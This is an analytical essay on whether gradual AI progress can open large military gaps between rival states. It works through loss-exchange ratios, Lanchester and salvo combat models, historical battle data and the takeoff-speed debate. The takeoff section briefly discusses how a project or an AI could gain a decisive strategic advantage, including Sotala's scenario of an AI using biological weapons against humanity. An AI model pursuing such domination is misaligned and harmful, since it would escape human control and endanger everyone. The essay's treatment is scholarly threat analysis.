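# Whether gradual AI progress can produce abrupt military differences between generations

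## What the question is and where it came from

A generation is a set of weapons or AI models that replaces an earlier set in the same role. A generation gap is the difference in military results between a force that uses the newest generation and one that uses the generation before. Historians have long studied such gaps between ships, aircraft and tanks. AI raises a new form of the question of how large these gaps are, because AI models improve in small, frequent steps. A force one step ahead might fight slightly better than its opponent, or it might win with hardly any losses.

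Suppose two brigades fight with the same drones, stock of munitions and number of trained crews. One uses an AI model released this autumn to pick targets, plan routes and manage supply. The other uses a model from the spring that scores a few points lower on most published tests. The fight could end almost level if the extra points came from skills neither brigade needed. The brigade with the newer model could win modestly, losing eighty vehicles while destroying a hundred. It could also find nearly every enemy vehicle before the enemy finds its own, and lose only five while destroying a hundred. Analysts compare such results using the loss-exchange ratio, the losses a side inflicts divided by the losses it suffers. The ratio is about 1, 1.25 or 20 in these three cases, though the gap in test scores is the same.

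The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put the problem more abstractly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They observe that people who want their country to race for AGI seem to imagine some capability level N at which AI dominates anyone who has only level N−1. Dominance might instead require level 30 against level 15. In that case, a rival that trails slightly can still defend itself, and the leader needs a very long lead to gain much. They treat this as an open question. They are also asking about dominating the whole world, which is much harder than winning one battle, so a lead of one level might decide a battle even if world domination takes a lead of fifteen.

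### Three meanings of "abrupt"

"Abrupt" can refer to a jump over time, a gap between rivals or a lopsided battle, and people arguing about AI often switch between these meanings.

A jump over time is a sudden rise in what AI can do, well above the earlier trend. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes two limiting cases. In one, capabilities improve gently as developers add resources, and in the other they improve abruptly. It places "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary ability in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity, between the two. Charts that average many skills can hide spiky progress, because the average can climb steadily while one skill of military value improves suddenly.

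A gap between rivals compares two actors on the same date, and it needs no jump at all. Suppose that some ability doubles every six months along a perfectly smooth curve, and that one state runs a year behind another. The leader then has four times the follower's ability on every day of the competition. If the doubling time falls to three months and the delay stays at a year, the ratio rises to sixteen. In general:

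ratio = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The formula applies only to a quantity that can keep doubling, which a percentage score on a test cannot do. For such a quantity, fast growth and a follower that stays behind are enough to produce a large gap. Conversely, a sudden jump in capability opens no gap if a developer sells the new model to both sides on the same day.

A battle is lopsided when the loss-exchange ratio is far from 1. This can happen without a jump and even without a gap in equipment. The strategist Andrew Krepinevich recounts in The National Interest's *Cavalry to Computer* that in 1940 the British and French armored forces roughly equaled the German ones in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios. Between the wars, the German military had worked out how to use these systems together and built the organization to do it. The British and French had not, and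 they "suffered grievously" for it.

Steady improvement can also produce a lopsided battle through a threshold effect, in which a small change in an input causes a large change in the outcome because the input crosses a limit. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a planning horizon, which they define as the number of successive decisions whose consequences a system can reliably work out under realistic limits of time and computing. Many operations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive at first and turn out badly only after a certain number of further decisions. Changes to supply arrangements are a classic case. If a trap becomes apparent only at the ninth decision, a planner that improves from four decisions to six gains nothing against it, but the same two-decision improvement from eight to ten lets a planner see the trap and set similar ones for an opponent that still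 sees only eight.

The argument is theoretical. Commanders in a real campaign work with hidden and false information, which limits how far ahead anyone can plan, and a staff that sees a trap late may still be able to pull back. But the mechanism doesn't require sudden progress in AI, so it is a fair answer to the claim that gradual progress guarantees small military differences.

### From a test score to political leverage

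An AI system's higher test score increases a government's power only through a chain of steps. The score has to reflect success at military tasks, that success has to improve weapons or staff work, the improvement has to change the result of a battle, and the result has to change what one government can make another do. An advantage can grow or shrink at each step, and these effects multiply, so an advantage that doubles at one step and falls to a tenth at the next ends up at a fifth of its original size.

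Some writing moves straight from better AI models to military power. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, calls military predominance "a derivative of AI model supremacy". The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, also from 2026, comes close to the opposite view. It puts open Chinese models roughly three to seven months behind the best American ones and calls that lead effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. But slow absorption does not erase a lead by itself. If two armies both take three years to field a model, the army that started with the newer model still ends up with the newer one. The lead disappears when the trailing side absorbs AI faster. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that a three-month gap can vanish if the other side is better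 at using AI to speed up its operations.

General tests do not reliably predict how well a model will perform military tasks. In February 2026 the US Army War College held a mock version of its oral comprehensive examination for AI models, with questions on subjects such as allied strategic options and military organizational culture. All four models passed, but *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* reports that the unscripted dialogue revealed differences that general-purpose evaluations had not shown, and that one model had a statistically significant advantage. Four models and one examination are limited evidence, and a model that discusses strategy well may not be good at conducting it. Still, the result suggests that models with similar scores on general tests may not be similarly useful to a military. Differences in general scores can also shrink in military use, because a better model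 can add little on tasks where the older one already succeeds almost every time.

Turning a capable model into a capable weapon takes a good deal of engineering. The Cipher Brief reports that most military AI systems work only with a network connection, which an enemy would try to cut early in a war. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access to its models only through the cloud, so the armed forces cannot build them into weapons, sensors or field equipment. Under those terms, a much better model could speed up planning at headquarters without helping a drone whose connection is jammed. The military difference between generations would be larger if the new model were the first that could run on the drone itself and finish an attack after the connection failed. Organization matters as much as hardware. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared an unready force to a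 guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut, and told Pruet and colleagues that the impact of AI on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process".

Better weapons do not guarantee victory either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a view, which they trace to Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. On this view, AI that makes each drone 10% better would add less strength than a factory that doubles the number of drones. The view fits long wars better than short ones, because a side that loses most of its force in the first week may never get to use its factories.

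The last step is political leverage, where even the largest military differences can lose their effect. Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from an action by making the expected harm to them too great or success too unlikely. As Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* stresses, there are different kinds of deterrence and of military AI, so the effect of one on the other depends on which kinds are involved. For nuclear powers, the crucial asset is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country that has it could lose every tank and drone it owns and still inflict intolerable damage on anyone trying to conquer it.

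A lead that overcame even this would be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could overpower all rivals if it chose to. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 defined it as a level of advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the holder must also be able to keep its position indefinitely. A lead that is overwhelming for six months and then fades would meet only Bostrom's definition.

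A state can also gain leverage before any battle. In an arms race, each state builds up its forces in response to the other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes a familiar cycle in which one state fields or demonstrates a capability and its rivals feel pressure to match it, which can harden each side's view of the other and, under some conditions, make war more likely. Governments therefore respond to the gaps in capability they expect as well as to existing ones.

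### Two earlier debates

Military writers were asking about sudden differences between forces long before modern AI. In the late 1970s Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, noticed that Soviet officers believed a period of major change in warfare had begun. The Americans were building the new sensors and precision weapons, but Soviet theorists were thinking hardest about the consequences. Marshall began to pursue the subject seriously around the Gulf War of 1991 and assigned the study to Krepinevich, then his military assistant, who finished it in July 1992. A research institute published it a decade later as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002).

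According to the study, a military revolution needs new technology, new systems built from it, new ways of operating and new organizations. Together these might raise capability by an order of magnitude or more over similar forces of the previous ten to twenty years. Krepinevich defined the revolution by the size of the change, not its speed. In his later essay he compared the process to water, which cools gradually and turns to ice only at the freezing point. The shift from wooden sailing ships to all-big-gun battleships was gradual, taking about half a century by his count. The office later replaced the term "military-technical revolution" with "revolution in military affairs", mainly because some readers thought the older term referred only to technology.

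In 1996 the strategist Colin Gray published his doubts that such an advantage would last, which Wirtz (2025) revisits in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*. Gray expected opponents to adapt to any method because it had worked. He also expected the new technology to spread fast, since so much of it came from commercial firms, and he warned that a force that relied on superior information would be vulnerable to any interruption of it. Wirtz notes that much of what looked revolutionary in the 1990s now seems rather mundane. Gray's point about commercial origins applies directly to AI, since private companies build the leading models.

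The other debate began among people who study the long-term risks of AI. Some of them imagined a single project whose AI would improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Robin Hanson argued for a more gradual course in 2008. Christiano (2018) renewed the case in *Takeoff speeds*, arguing that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI would come first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces this history. The gradual course, in which AI transforms the world through continuous and accelerating progress, is called gradual, slow or soft takeoff.

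Many people have inferred that if AI progress is gradual, some rival will always be close behind and no single actor can dominate. This doesn't follow, because progress can be gradual over time and still leave a large gap between rivals. Kokotajlo disputed the inference in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), and Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if an intelligence explosion was rapid (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Kaj Sotala had made a different objection in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), arguing that where attack is easier than defense, a small edge in one crucial skill may be enough. He had in mind an AI using biological weapons against humanity, but the logic applies equally to two states.

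### Models that last months and weapons that last decades

Krepinevich expected the intervals between military revolutions to shorten and weapons to become obsolete sooner. This has happened far more in software than in hardware. Leading developers now replace their best models within months, while aircraft and submarines stay in service for decades. *AI and International Security* (Laird, 2026), a commentary on the OpenAI paper of the same name, points out that the US Navy plans to operate its Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles, until the 2080s. Even modest modifications to nuclear warheads typically take a decade, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025).

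Pruet and colleagues illustrate the risk with the Columbia-class submarines. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the next decade would bring a century of progress. By 2040 the science would reach a level otherwise expected around 2130, some fifty years after the submarines are due to retire, and the last of the twelve boats would not yet have made its first deployment. These submarines deter only as long as they are hard to find, and no navy could redesign and rebuild them at that pace. The scenario is not a forecast, and it assumes that faster science promptly leads to working sensors in the ocean.

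A generation gap is also harder to see because one airframe can outlast many AI models. Two air forces with identical aircraft could be several software generations apart, and counting their aircraft would not reveal the difference. The aircraft still limits what new software can add, because a new model cannot give it more fuel, a larger radar or more missiles.

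## Combat models: when a small improvement changes the outcome

A combat model is a set of equations or a computer simulation that calculates the losses of two forces from their size and quality. The simplest ones isolate a single mechanism to show how a slightly better AI model could affect a battle. Some mechanisms only amplify improvements, so a 1% improvement in a planner or a weapon changes the result by perhaps 5% or 20%, and the next 1% has about the same effect. Others have a threshold, so most improvements change little, but the one that crosses it decides the battle.

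### Long chains of steps

An attack on a distant target is a chain. A force has to find the target, identify it, pass on its position, choose a weapon, plan a route, get past the defenses, hit and check the result, and most of these break down into smaller steps. Suppose there are 20 steps, all of them must succeed, and each succeeds with the same probability whatever happened before. Then:

chance of success = (reliability of one step)^20

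The whole attack succeeds 12% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, 36% at 95% reliability, and 82% at 99%. The three systems would look fairly similar in a test of single steps, yet a force with the best of them would complete almost seven times as many attacks as a force with the worst.

This is amplification, because the success rate rises continuously with the reliability of each step. With 20 steps, making each step 1% more reliable raises the success rate by about a fifth, and longer chains amplify more. A commander can add a threshold by using only systems that complete the attack at least four times in five. That commander would reject a system that is 95% reliable at each step but use one that is 99% reliable. Progress at either end of the curve is also easy to miss. Raising the reliability of each step from 50% to 60% leaves a 20-step attack all but impossible, and raising it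 from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only about two percentage points to a 98% success rate.

Real chains of steps usually fail less often than this calculation suggests. If failures cluster in a few hard missions, a system that succeeds at 90% of steps completes more than 12% of its attacks, so a newer system can improve on it less. Recovery matters even more. If the 90% system detects every failed step and can retry it once, it succeeds at 99% of steps and completes 82% of its attacks. Careful staff work could therefore give an older model the results of a newer one, as long as the battle leaves time for second attempts.

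### Lanchester's square law

The best-known equations of combat are named after Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published them during the First World War. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, traces the idea back to J. V. Chase, a US Navy lieutenant who worked it out in 1902 to settle an argument at the Naval War College about concentrating fire. Chase's paper stayed classified until 1972.

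Let R and G be the numbers of red and green units still fighting. Let r and g be their effectiveness, meaning the number of enemy units that each one destroys per unit of time. If every unit can see and shoot at the enemy, then:

dR/dt = −g × G

dG/dt = −r × R

Each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other and integrates, which yields a quantity that stays the same throughout the fight:

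r × R² − g × G² = constant

If this quantity starts positive, it stays positive, so only green can run out of units. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and takes longer to shoot down. In MacKay's example, green units are three times as effective as red ones, but red wins because it has twice as many units, and two squared is more than three.

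Suppose two sides start with 100 units each, and one side is k times as effective as the other. If they fight to the end, the more effective side has 100 × √(1 − 1/k) units left.

| Effectiveness ratio (k) | Survivors out of 100 | Loss-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 1.2 | 41 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 71 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 87 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 95 | 19.5 |

The outcome changes abruptly at parity. Two equal forces destroy each other completely, but an edge of just 1% leaves one side with ten units and the other with none. Beyond parity, the loss-exchange ratio grows steadily. It always lies between k and 2k, so doubling effectiveness roughly doubles the ratio. For one brigade to lose five vehicles while destroying a hundred, it would have to be about ten times as effective as its opponent, and a few extra points on a test are unlikely to produce that advantage. Even the abrupt change at parity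 depends on a fight to the finish. If both forces break off early, while their numbers are still close, the loss-exchange ratio is barely above k, and a force with a 1% edge gains almost nothing from it.

In this model, better coordination can do more than better shooting. Chase imagined two sides with eight identical ships each, where one ship on one side is temporarily masked and cannot fight. The full side destroys the other seven, then the masked ship, and finishes with the equivalent of 3.74 intact ships. If all the ships had fought at once, none would have survived on either side. MacKay's green force loses to a united red force twice its size, but wins with nearly 60% of its units left if it can fight the two halves of the red force one after the other. Software that helps a commander use every unit at once, or attack the enemy while it is divided, could turn a defeat into a victory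 without improving any weapon.

Better aim has a similar effect. A force that knows only the general area of its enemy has to fire blind, and its shots hit less often as the targets thin out. When both sides fire blind, the square disappears and the loss-exchange ratio equals k. When only one side can aim, the result is lopsided even between forces that look equal. Suppose each side has 100 units and both inflict losses at the same rate in the first minute. A model that combines one equation of each type leaves the aiming side with 50 units and the blind side with none. An AI system that locates targets a force previously had to guess at would give it this kind of advantage, which lasts until the enemy finds a way to aim too or to hide again.

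### Salvos and overloaded defenses

Guns wear an enemy down, whereas missiles arrive together. Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, built his salvo model for this kind of fighting. According to Wills (2022), it has become a standard way of understanding combat with cruise missiles. The core is one line of arithmetic:

ships lost = (accurate missiles fired − missiles intercepted) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship

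The number of ships disabled cannot fall below zero or exceed the number present. Suppose each side has ten ships, each ship fires four accurate missiles and can shoot down three, and two hits disable a ship. Each fleet faces forty missiles and shoots down thirty, and the remaining ten disable five of its ships. In the table below, one side keeps these older ships while the other gets newer ones, and both fire at the same moment.

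| The newer ships | Newer side loses | Older side loses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 missiles, 3 interceptions (no improvement) | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 5 missiles, 3 interceptions | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 4 missiles, 4 interceptions | none | 5 of 10 |
| 5 missiles, 4 interceptions | none | 10 of 10 |
| 5 missiles, 4 interceptions, against 14 older ships | 8 of 10 | 4 of 14 |

In this model, giving each ship one more missile and one more interception turns an even fight into one where the improved side destroys the enemy fleet without losing a ship. Under Lanchester's law, improvements that small have only a modest effect. The salvo model behaves differently because losses depend on the difference between two large numbers. When those numbers are close, a moderate change in either can double the difference or eliminate it. Of all the simple models, this one best supports the idea that gradual progress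 can produce an abrupt military gap.

Such a gap can be fragile, as the last row shows. Fourteen of the older ships fire 56 missiles, sixteen get through, and the newer fleet loses eight of its ten ships while disabling only four. In *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, Hughes (1995) found that having more ships was the most consistently valuable advantage. A fleet with half as many ships needs each ship to be twice as good at striking, intercepting and absorbing hits to reach parity. He called a fight unstable when the side with the greater combat potential can't count on winning, and attributed the instability to firepower that was too great relative to the ships' ability to survive.

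How sharp the threshold is in practice depends on how defenses fail. Hughes assumed that interceptors stop every missile up to their capacity and none after that, while decoys draw off a fixed share of whatever arrives. If all defenses worked like decoys and stopped 75% of incoming missiles, raising the salvo from 40 to 50 would raise losses proportionally, from 5 ships to 6.25. A battery that runs out of interceptors behaves more like Hughes's interceptors, and jamming behaves more like his decoys. Even with fixed-share defenses, though, a small improvement in the share stopped, from 90% to 95%, halves the number of hits.

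Software alone could push an attacker over the threshold. Suppose each ship can protect only itself and can stop four missiles. Forty missiles spread evenly over ten ships would all be stopped, but the same forty would disable six ships if the attacker sent six at each. Hughes noted that the best distribution is easy to calculate when the attacker knows everything and controls its fire perfectly. He doubted that commanders would come close to it, since they had failed to even when the targets were in plain sight. An AI system that tracked targets and assigned missiles faster than a human staff could bring them closer to the best distribution without any new missiles.

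### Rating gaps in repeated contests

Chess players compare their strength using Elo ratings, and testers rank AI models in a similar way. A gap in ratings translates into an expected score, which counts a win as one and a draw as half:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

An Elo lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The curve has no threshold. It is steepest at parity and flattens as the lead grows, so the first 100 points add 14 percentage points, while going from 400 to 500 adds fewer than four.

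A rating advantage matters more over a series of contests than in a single one. If a side wins each contest 64% of the time, with no draws, it wins a majority of nine contests 81% of the time. In a military campaign, unlike a chess match, the loser of the first battle usually enters the second with a weaker force, which increases the winner's advantage, although the loser also learns. Ratings have a more basic limit as a guide to war because they are based on who won and not on the margin. A side with a 400-point lead wins about ten times for every loss, but those wins could be narrow or overwhelming, so a loss-exchange ratio can't be calculated from ratings alone.

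### Seeing and shooting first

All of these models assume that both sides fight from the start, but a side that finds its enemy first may be able to strike before the enemy can respond. Hughes illustrates this with the aircraft carriers of 1942, when one carrier's planes could, on average, put about one enemy carrier out of action. Suppose three carriers face two. If the three strike first, they eliminate both opponents and lose nothing. If the two strike first, they reduce the three to one, which cannot win even if it strikes back. If both sides launch at once, the larger side wins with one carrier left. In a gun battle between fleets of the same size as these, the larger side would have lost the equivalent of only 0.76 of a ship.

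By Hughes's count, 13 of the 23 carriers that fought in the four big carrier battles of 1942 were put out of action. The advantage of striking first then shrank quickly. By the Battle of the Marianas in June 1944, American fighters and anti-aircraft guns were so effective that Hughes's equations matched the result only after he added a term for defense.

A slightly better sensor can let one side hit the other before it fires back, depending on the speeds and distances involved. Suppose two groups of ships approach each other at a combined 20 meters per second, carry missiles that fly at 300 meters per second, and fire as soon as they detect the enemy. The older radar detects a ship at 30 kilometers. A radar with 5% more range detects the enemy 75 seconds earlier, but the missiles take 105 seconds to arrive, so the enemy fires back before they land. With 10% more range, the head start is 150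 seconds and the flight takes 110, so the first salvo lands before the enemy can fire. In this example, a few percent of extra range turns an exchange of fire into an unanswered attack, and further improvement adds much less.

Random searching makes the threshold less sharp. If two scouts wander through a forest looking for each other, the chance that the better one sees the other first is its detection rate divided by the sum of both rates. A scout that detects 10% faster wins 52% of the encounters, and one that detects twice as fast wins 67%. Cluttered terrain, decoys and bad weather make real battles more like this case, while open sea and open sky favor the side with the longer range.

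### Where improvements fade

Physics can absorb much of an improvement before it reaches the battle. A radar sends out a pulse that weakens with the square of the distance, and the echo weakens by the square again on its way back. The returning signal therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance:

detection range ∝ (radar signature of the target)^(1/4)

The signature measures how strongly the target reflects radar waves. Halving it shortens the detection range by only 16%, and halving the range requires a sixteenfold cut in the signature. By the same rule, a program that can pick out echoes half as strong as before, which is an impressive result in signal processing, extends the range at sea by only 19%.

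A moderate gain can still change the outcome. In the example of the two groups of ships, 19% more range is well above what one side needs to fire the first salvo without a reply. One mechanism can reduce an improvement and the next can turn what remains into a decisive advantage, so an analyst has to trace the improvement's effect through to combat.

Staff work seems to have diminishing returns too. MacKay considers an army that keeps one headquarters company for every three fighting companies. That split makes sense only if 10% more support per fighting unit makes the unit about 5% more effective. On the same assumption, AI that doubled the useful output of every headquarters would raise effectiveness by about 41%. Under Lanchester's law, that would give a loss-exchange ratio of about 2.2 in a fight to the finish, which is a serious advantage but far from a rout.

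In other cases, further improvement stops helping. A brigade with 60 guided munitions gains little from software that finds 120 targets instead of 100, because it already had more targets than it could attack. In the salvo example, a fleet that already disables all ten enemy ships with five missiles each cannot disable any more with a sixth. The extra hits might sink some of the disabled ships, and Hughes valued a surplus as insurance against mistakes and bad luck, but the enemy's firepower is already gone. A new AI generation can therefore seem disappointing in an army that is short of munitions and transformative in one that has shells to spare but too few targets.

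### How the models compare with real battles

Lanchester's square law has a mixed record. A 1954 study by J. H. Engel found that it matched American casualties on Iwo Jima reasonably well. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found that the law predicted losses in the 1943 tank battle at Kursk less accurately than simply using the average. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes such failures to chance, which makes real battles diverge from the equations' smooth curves.

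Chance may not be the whole explanation. In 1962 the analyst D. Willard studied land battles fought between 1618 and 1905 and estimated an exponent that should be 0 under the square law, 1 when both sides fire blind, and between the two for a mixture. His estimates ran from −0.27 to −0.87. Taken literally, these values would mean that troops become deadlier as they suffer casualties. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, repeated the calculation for 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944 and got −0.59. Fain had expected short engagements to fit better than long battles because troops would spend more of the time fighting. The fit improved somewhat when Fain separated hasty defenses from prepared and fortified ones, which suggests that differences in tactics had affected the results.

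MacKay partly defends the equations by noting that they assume constant slaughter, during which people are unlikely to keep good daily records, and that the good records that exist tend to describe a series of small, separate fights. But attempts to improve the equations with more flexible exponents have produced a different best fit for almost every battle, which makes the adjusted equations useless for predicting the next one.

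Simple comparisons of numbers do little better. One US Army publication held that a defender has about an even chance against an attacker three times as strong, according to the Dupuy Institute, a research organization that collects data on historical combat. The institute also examined the force ratios in a later Army planning manual and found that none had been proven valid. *Predicting Battle Outcomes with Classification Trees* (Coban, 2001) analyzed 658 battles fought between 1600 and 1982, of which attackers won 60%. An earlier analysis cited in the paper found that attackers with at least a three-to-one advantage in numbers won only 68% of the time.

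In *Military Power*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle writes that the standard measures of national capability are "no better than coin flips" at predicting military outcomes. Michael Beckley studied 381 battles since 1900 and found that income per person was the best single predictor of the winner (summarized in The Wilson Quarterly, 2010). He argues that economic development brings technology, infrastructure and skilled people, so money spent on weapons goes further.

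These findings understate how much numbers matter, because commanders choose when to attack. A general with few troops will usually attack only when something else favors him, such as surprise or a demoralized enemy. Most battles that would have been lost for lack of troops were never fought, so they are missing from the record.

Armies of similar size can still suffer very unequal losses. The Dupuy Institute compared Eastern Front attacks in which the two sides were roughly equal in size. In 12 Soviet attacks, the attackers lost 4.8 men for every defender lost. In 21 German attacks, the attackers lost 0.4. The samples are small, but this twelvefold difference is larger than most of the effects in the Lanchester table. The institute attributes it to human factors, so armies that use the same AI model could also differ this much.

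Coban's data include historians' ratings of such factors for each battle. Attackers with better leadership won 92% of the time, and attackers with better intelligence about the enemy won 91%. Attackers with better technology won less often, in 18 of 26 battles (69%). But the historians saw a clear technological edge on either side in only 32 of the 625 battles they rated, so most of the record involves forces with similar weapons and provides little evidence about generation gaps. The ratings are also suspect, as Coban acknowledges, because historians who know who won may credit the winner with better leadership.

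Naval models have done better, Hughes explains, because there are no hills or trenches at sea to shelter a defender, and because fleets win by disabling ships, while armies often win by pinning the enemy down or making it retreat. Thomas Beall, a student at the Postgraduate School, tested simple equations against 14 naval battles from the two world wars and concluded that they represented the fighting fairly. But he had to supply details of what had actually happened, including which ships opened fire, when, at whom, and how often they hit. Hughes concludes that without that information, no model, however complex, has predictive power. Evidence on missile warfare was even scarcer, since as of 1992 no two fleets had fought a major battle with missiles. Another student, Jeffrey Cares, compared the salvo equations with 275 simulated battles instead. The main discrepancies arose because ships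 wasted missiles on targets that others had already hit, a kind of friction that better software might reduce.

Larger official models are not necessarily more trustworthy. Taylor (1997), in *Consistent Scoring of Weapons and Aggregation of Forces*, examined TACWAR, a simulation the US Joint Staff used at the time. TACWAR took its casualty figures from historical curves that relate losses to the ratio of forces, but its designers calculated that ratio with a different weapon-scoring system from the one used for the curves. Taylor doubted that the combination had any scientific validity. An analyst would make the same mistake by raising a drone's score because it had a better AI model and then reading the expected losses off an old curve.

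An analyst can use the simple models to decide which quantity to measure. A claim that next year's AI will overwhelm this year's air defenses is plausible if attacks already come close to exhausting the interceptors, and much less so if the defenders have twice as many as they need. A claim about faster planning depends on how many steps the plan has and whether staff can correct errors along the way. A claim about a better sensor depends on whether the extra warning time exceeds the time a missile needs to arrive. These are facts about a particular battlefield, which a general test of an AI model doesn't measure.

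Past battles are a poor substitute for such measurements when weapons are changing. Coban trained a statistical model on 125 consecutive battles, used it to predict the next one, and repeated this 533 times, moving forward through the centuries. Leadership was the best predictor of the winner in the early battles, initiative by the First World War, and tanks and air support from the Second World War on. The predictions failed for the battles of the Second World War, when armies introduced new weapons and new tactics together.

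## How long a lead must last to decide a war

Combat models compare two forces on a single day. But a government that gets a better AI model first still has to use it to build a better force and then win, while its rivals are catching up. Its clock-time lead, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current position, therefore matters. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried to work out how long a decisive lead would have to be, but later found a mistake in his argument.

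### A 30-year lead, compressed

Kokotajlo began with a remark by Christiano, who expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted this picture and argued in 2019 that a single project could still pull far ahead. His argument has five premises:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world.
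2. AI may make progress 10 to 100 times faster.
3. The lead a conqueror needs shrinks in proportion, to 3 years at 10 times the speed and 0.3 years, or about four months, at 100 times.
4. Leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common in technology, and an AI project could have one.
5. The project could keep its lead for the few years that matter.

He put the chance that some project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage this way at 30% or more.

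To support the first premise, Kokotajlo imagined sending countries back in time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have an Elo rating about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, which corresponds to an expected score of 91%. He notes that he isn't a historian, and the thought experiment leaves out supply. Factories in 1910 could not have made enough fuel, ammunition and spare parts for a 1939 army, so its tanks might have stopped long before the war ended. The Germany he imagined was also 30 years ahead in everything from steel to officer training, whereas a state that leads only in AI starts with much the same factories and weapons as its rivals.

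Kokotajlo defended the last premise by arguing that leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project does.

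In his main scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead, and leaks cut its lead to six months. He equated that six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach the 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

### Ideas ahead and years ahead

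Kokotajlo himself found a more basic flaw, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has withheld 300 ideas from its follower. If the follower gains 100 ideas a year, it needs 3 years to reach the leader's present position. If general progress then speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs only 0.3 years. The leader's lead in time has shrunk by nine-tenths, even though none of its 300 ideas has leaked.

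Under Kokotajlo's own rule, the lead needed for conquest shrinks by the same factor:

| | Follower gains 100 ideas a year | Follower gains 1,000 ideas a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time lead from 300 withheld ideas | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| Time lead needed for conquest | 30 years | 3 years |
| The same requirement in ideas | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The leader has a tenth of the lead it needs both before and after the acceleration, so faster progress alone brings it no closer to domination. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a 3-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

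If each project instead relied entirely on its own discoveries, the leader would keep its 3-year lead, and its stock of withheld ideas would grow from 300 to 3,000 as both sides sped up. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

Shared discoveries advance both projects equally, which can shorten a lead in time even as the gap in ideas grows. Suppose the leader starts 300 ideas ahead, both projects gain 900 public ideas a year, and the leader adds 100 of its own while the follower adds 90. After a year the leader is 310 ideas ahead, but the follower gains 990 a year and so is less than four months behind. How long a lead lasts therefore depends heavily on how much of the progress stays private. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically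 relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough, but he did not base that figure on a calculation.

A lead that stays constant in time can still become an enormous gap in output. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, considers economies in which AI does the work and output pays for more AI and robots. Larger economies then grow faster:

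Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace of growth. Each economy approaches a date at which the formula gives infinite output, so the formula must fail before then. If that date is year 10 for the leader and year 11 for the follower, the follower is always exactly one year behind. The leader's output is 1.1 times the follower's at the start, twice as large after 9 years and 11 times as large after 9.9 years.

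The formula assumes that the two economies don't trade or copy each other. Davidson considers copying the most convincing objection, since a follower can adopt inventions without having to make them. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

### A major power, but perhaps not a company

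Christiano believed AI would develop gradually, but he accepted more of Kokotajlo's conclusion than Kokotajlo had expected. In a comment quoted in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily". He added that this would tend to take less and less time if economic and technological progress accelerated.

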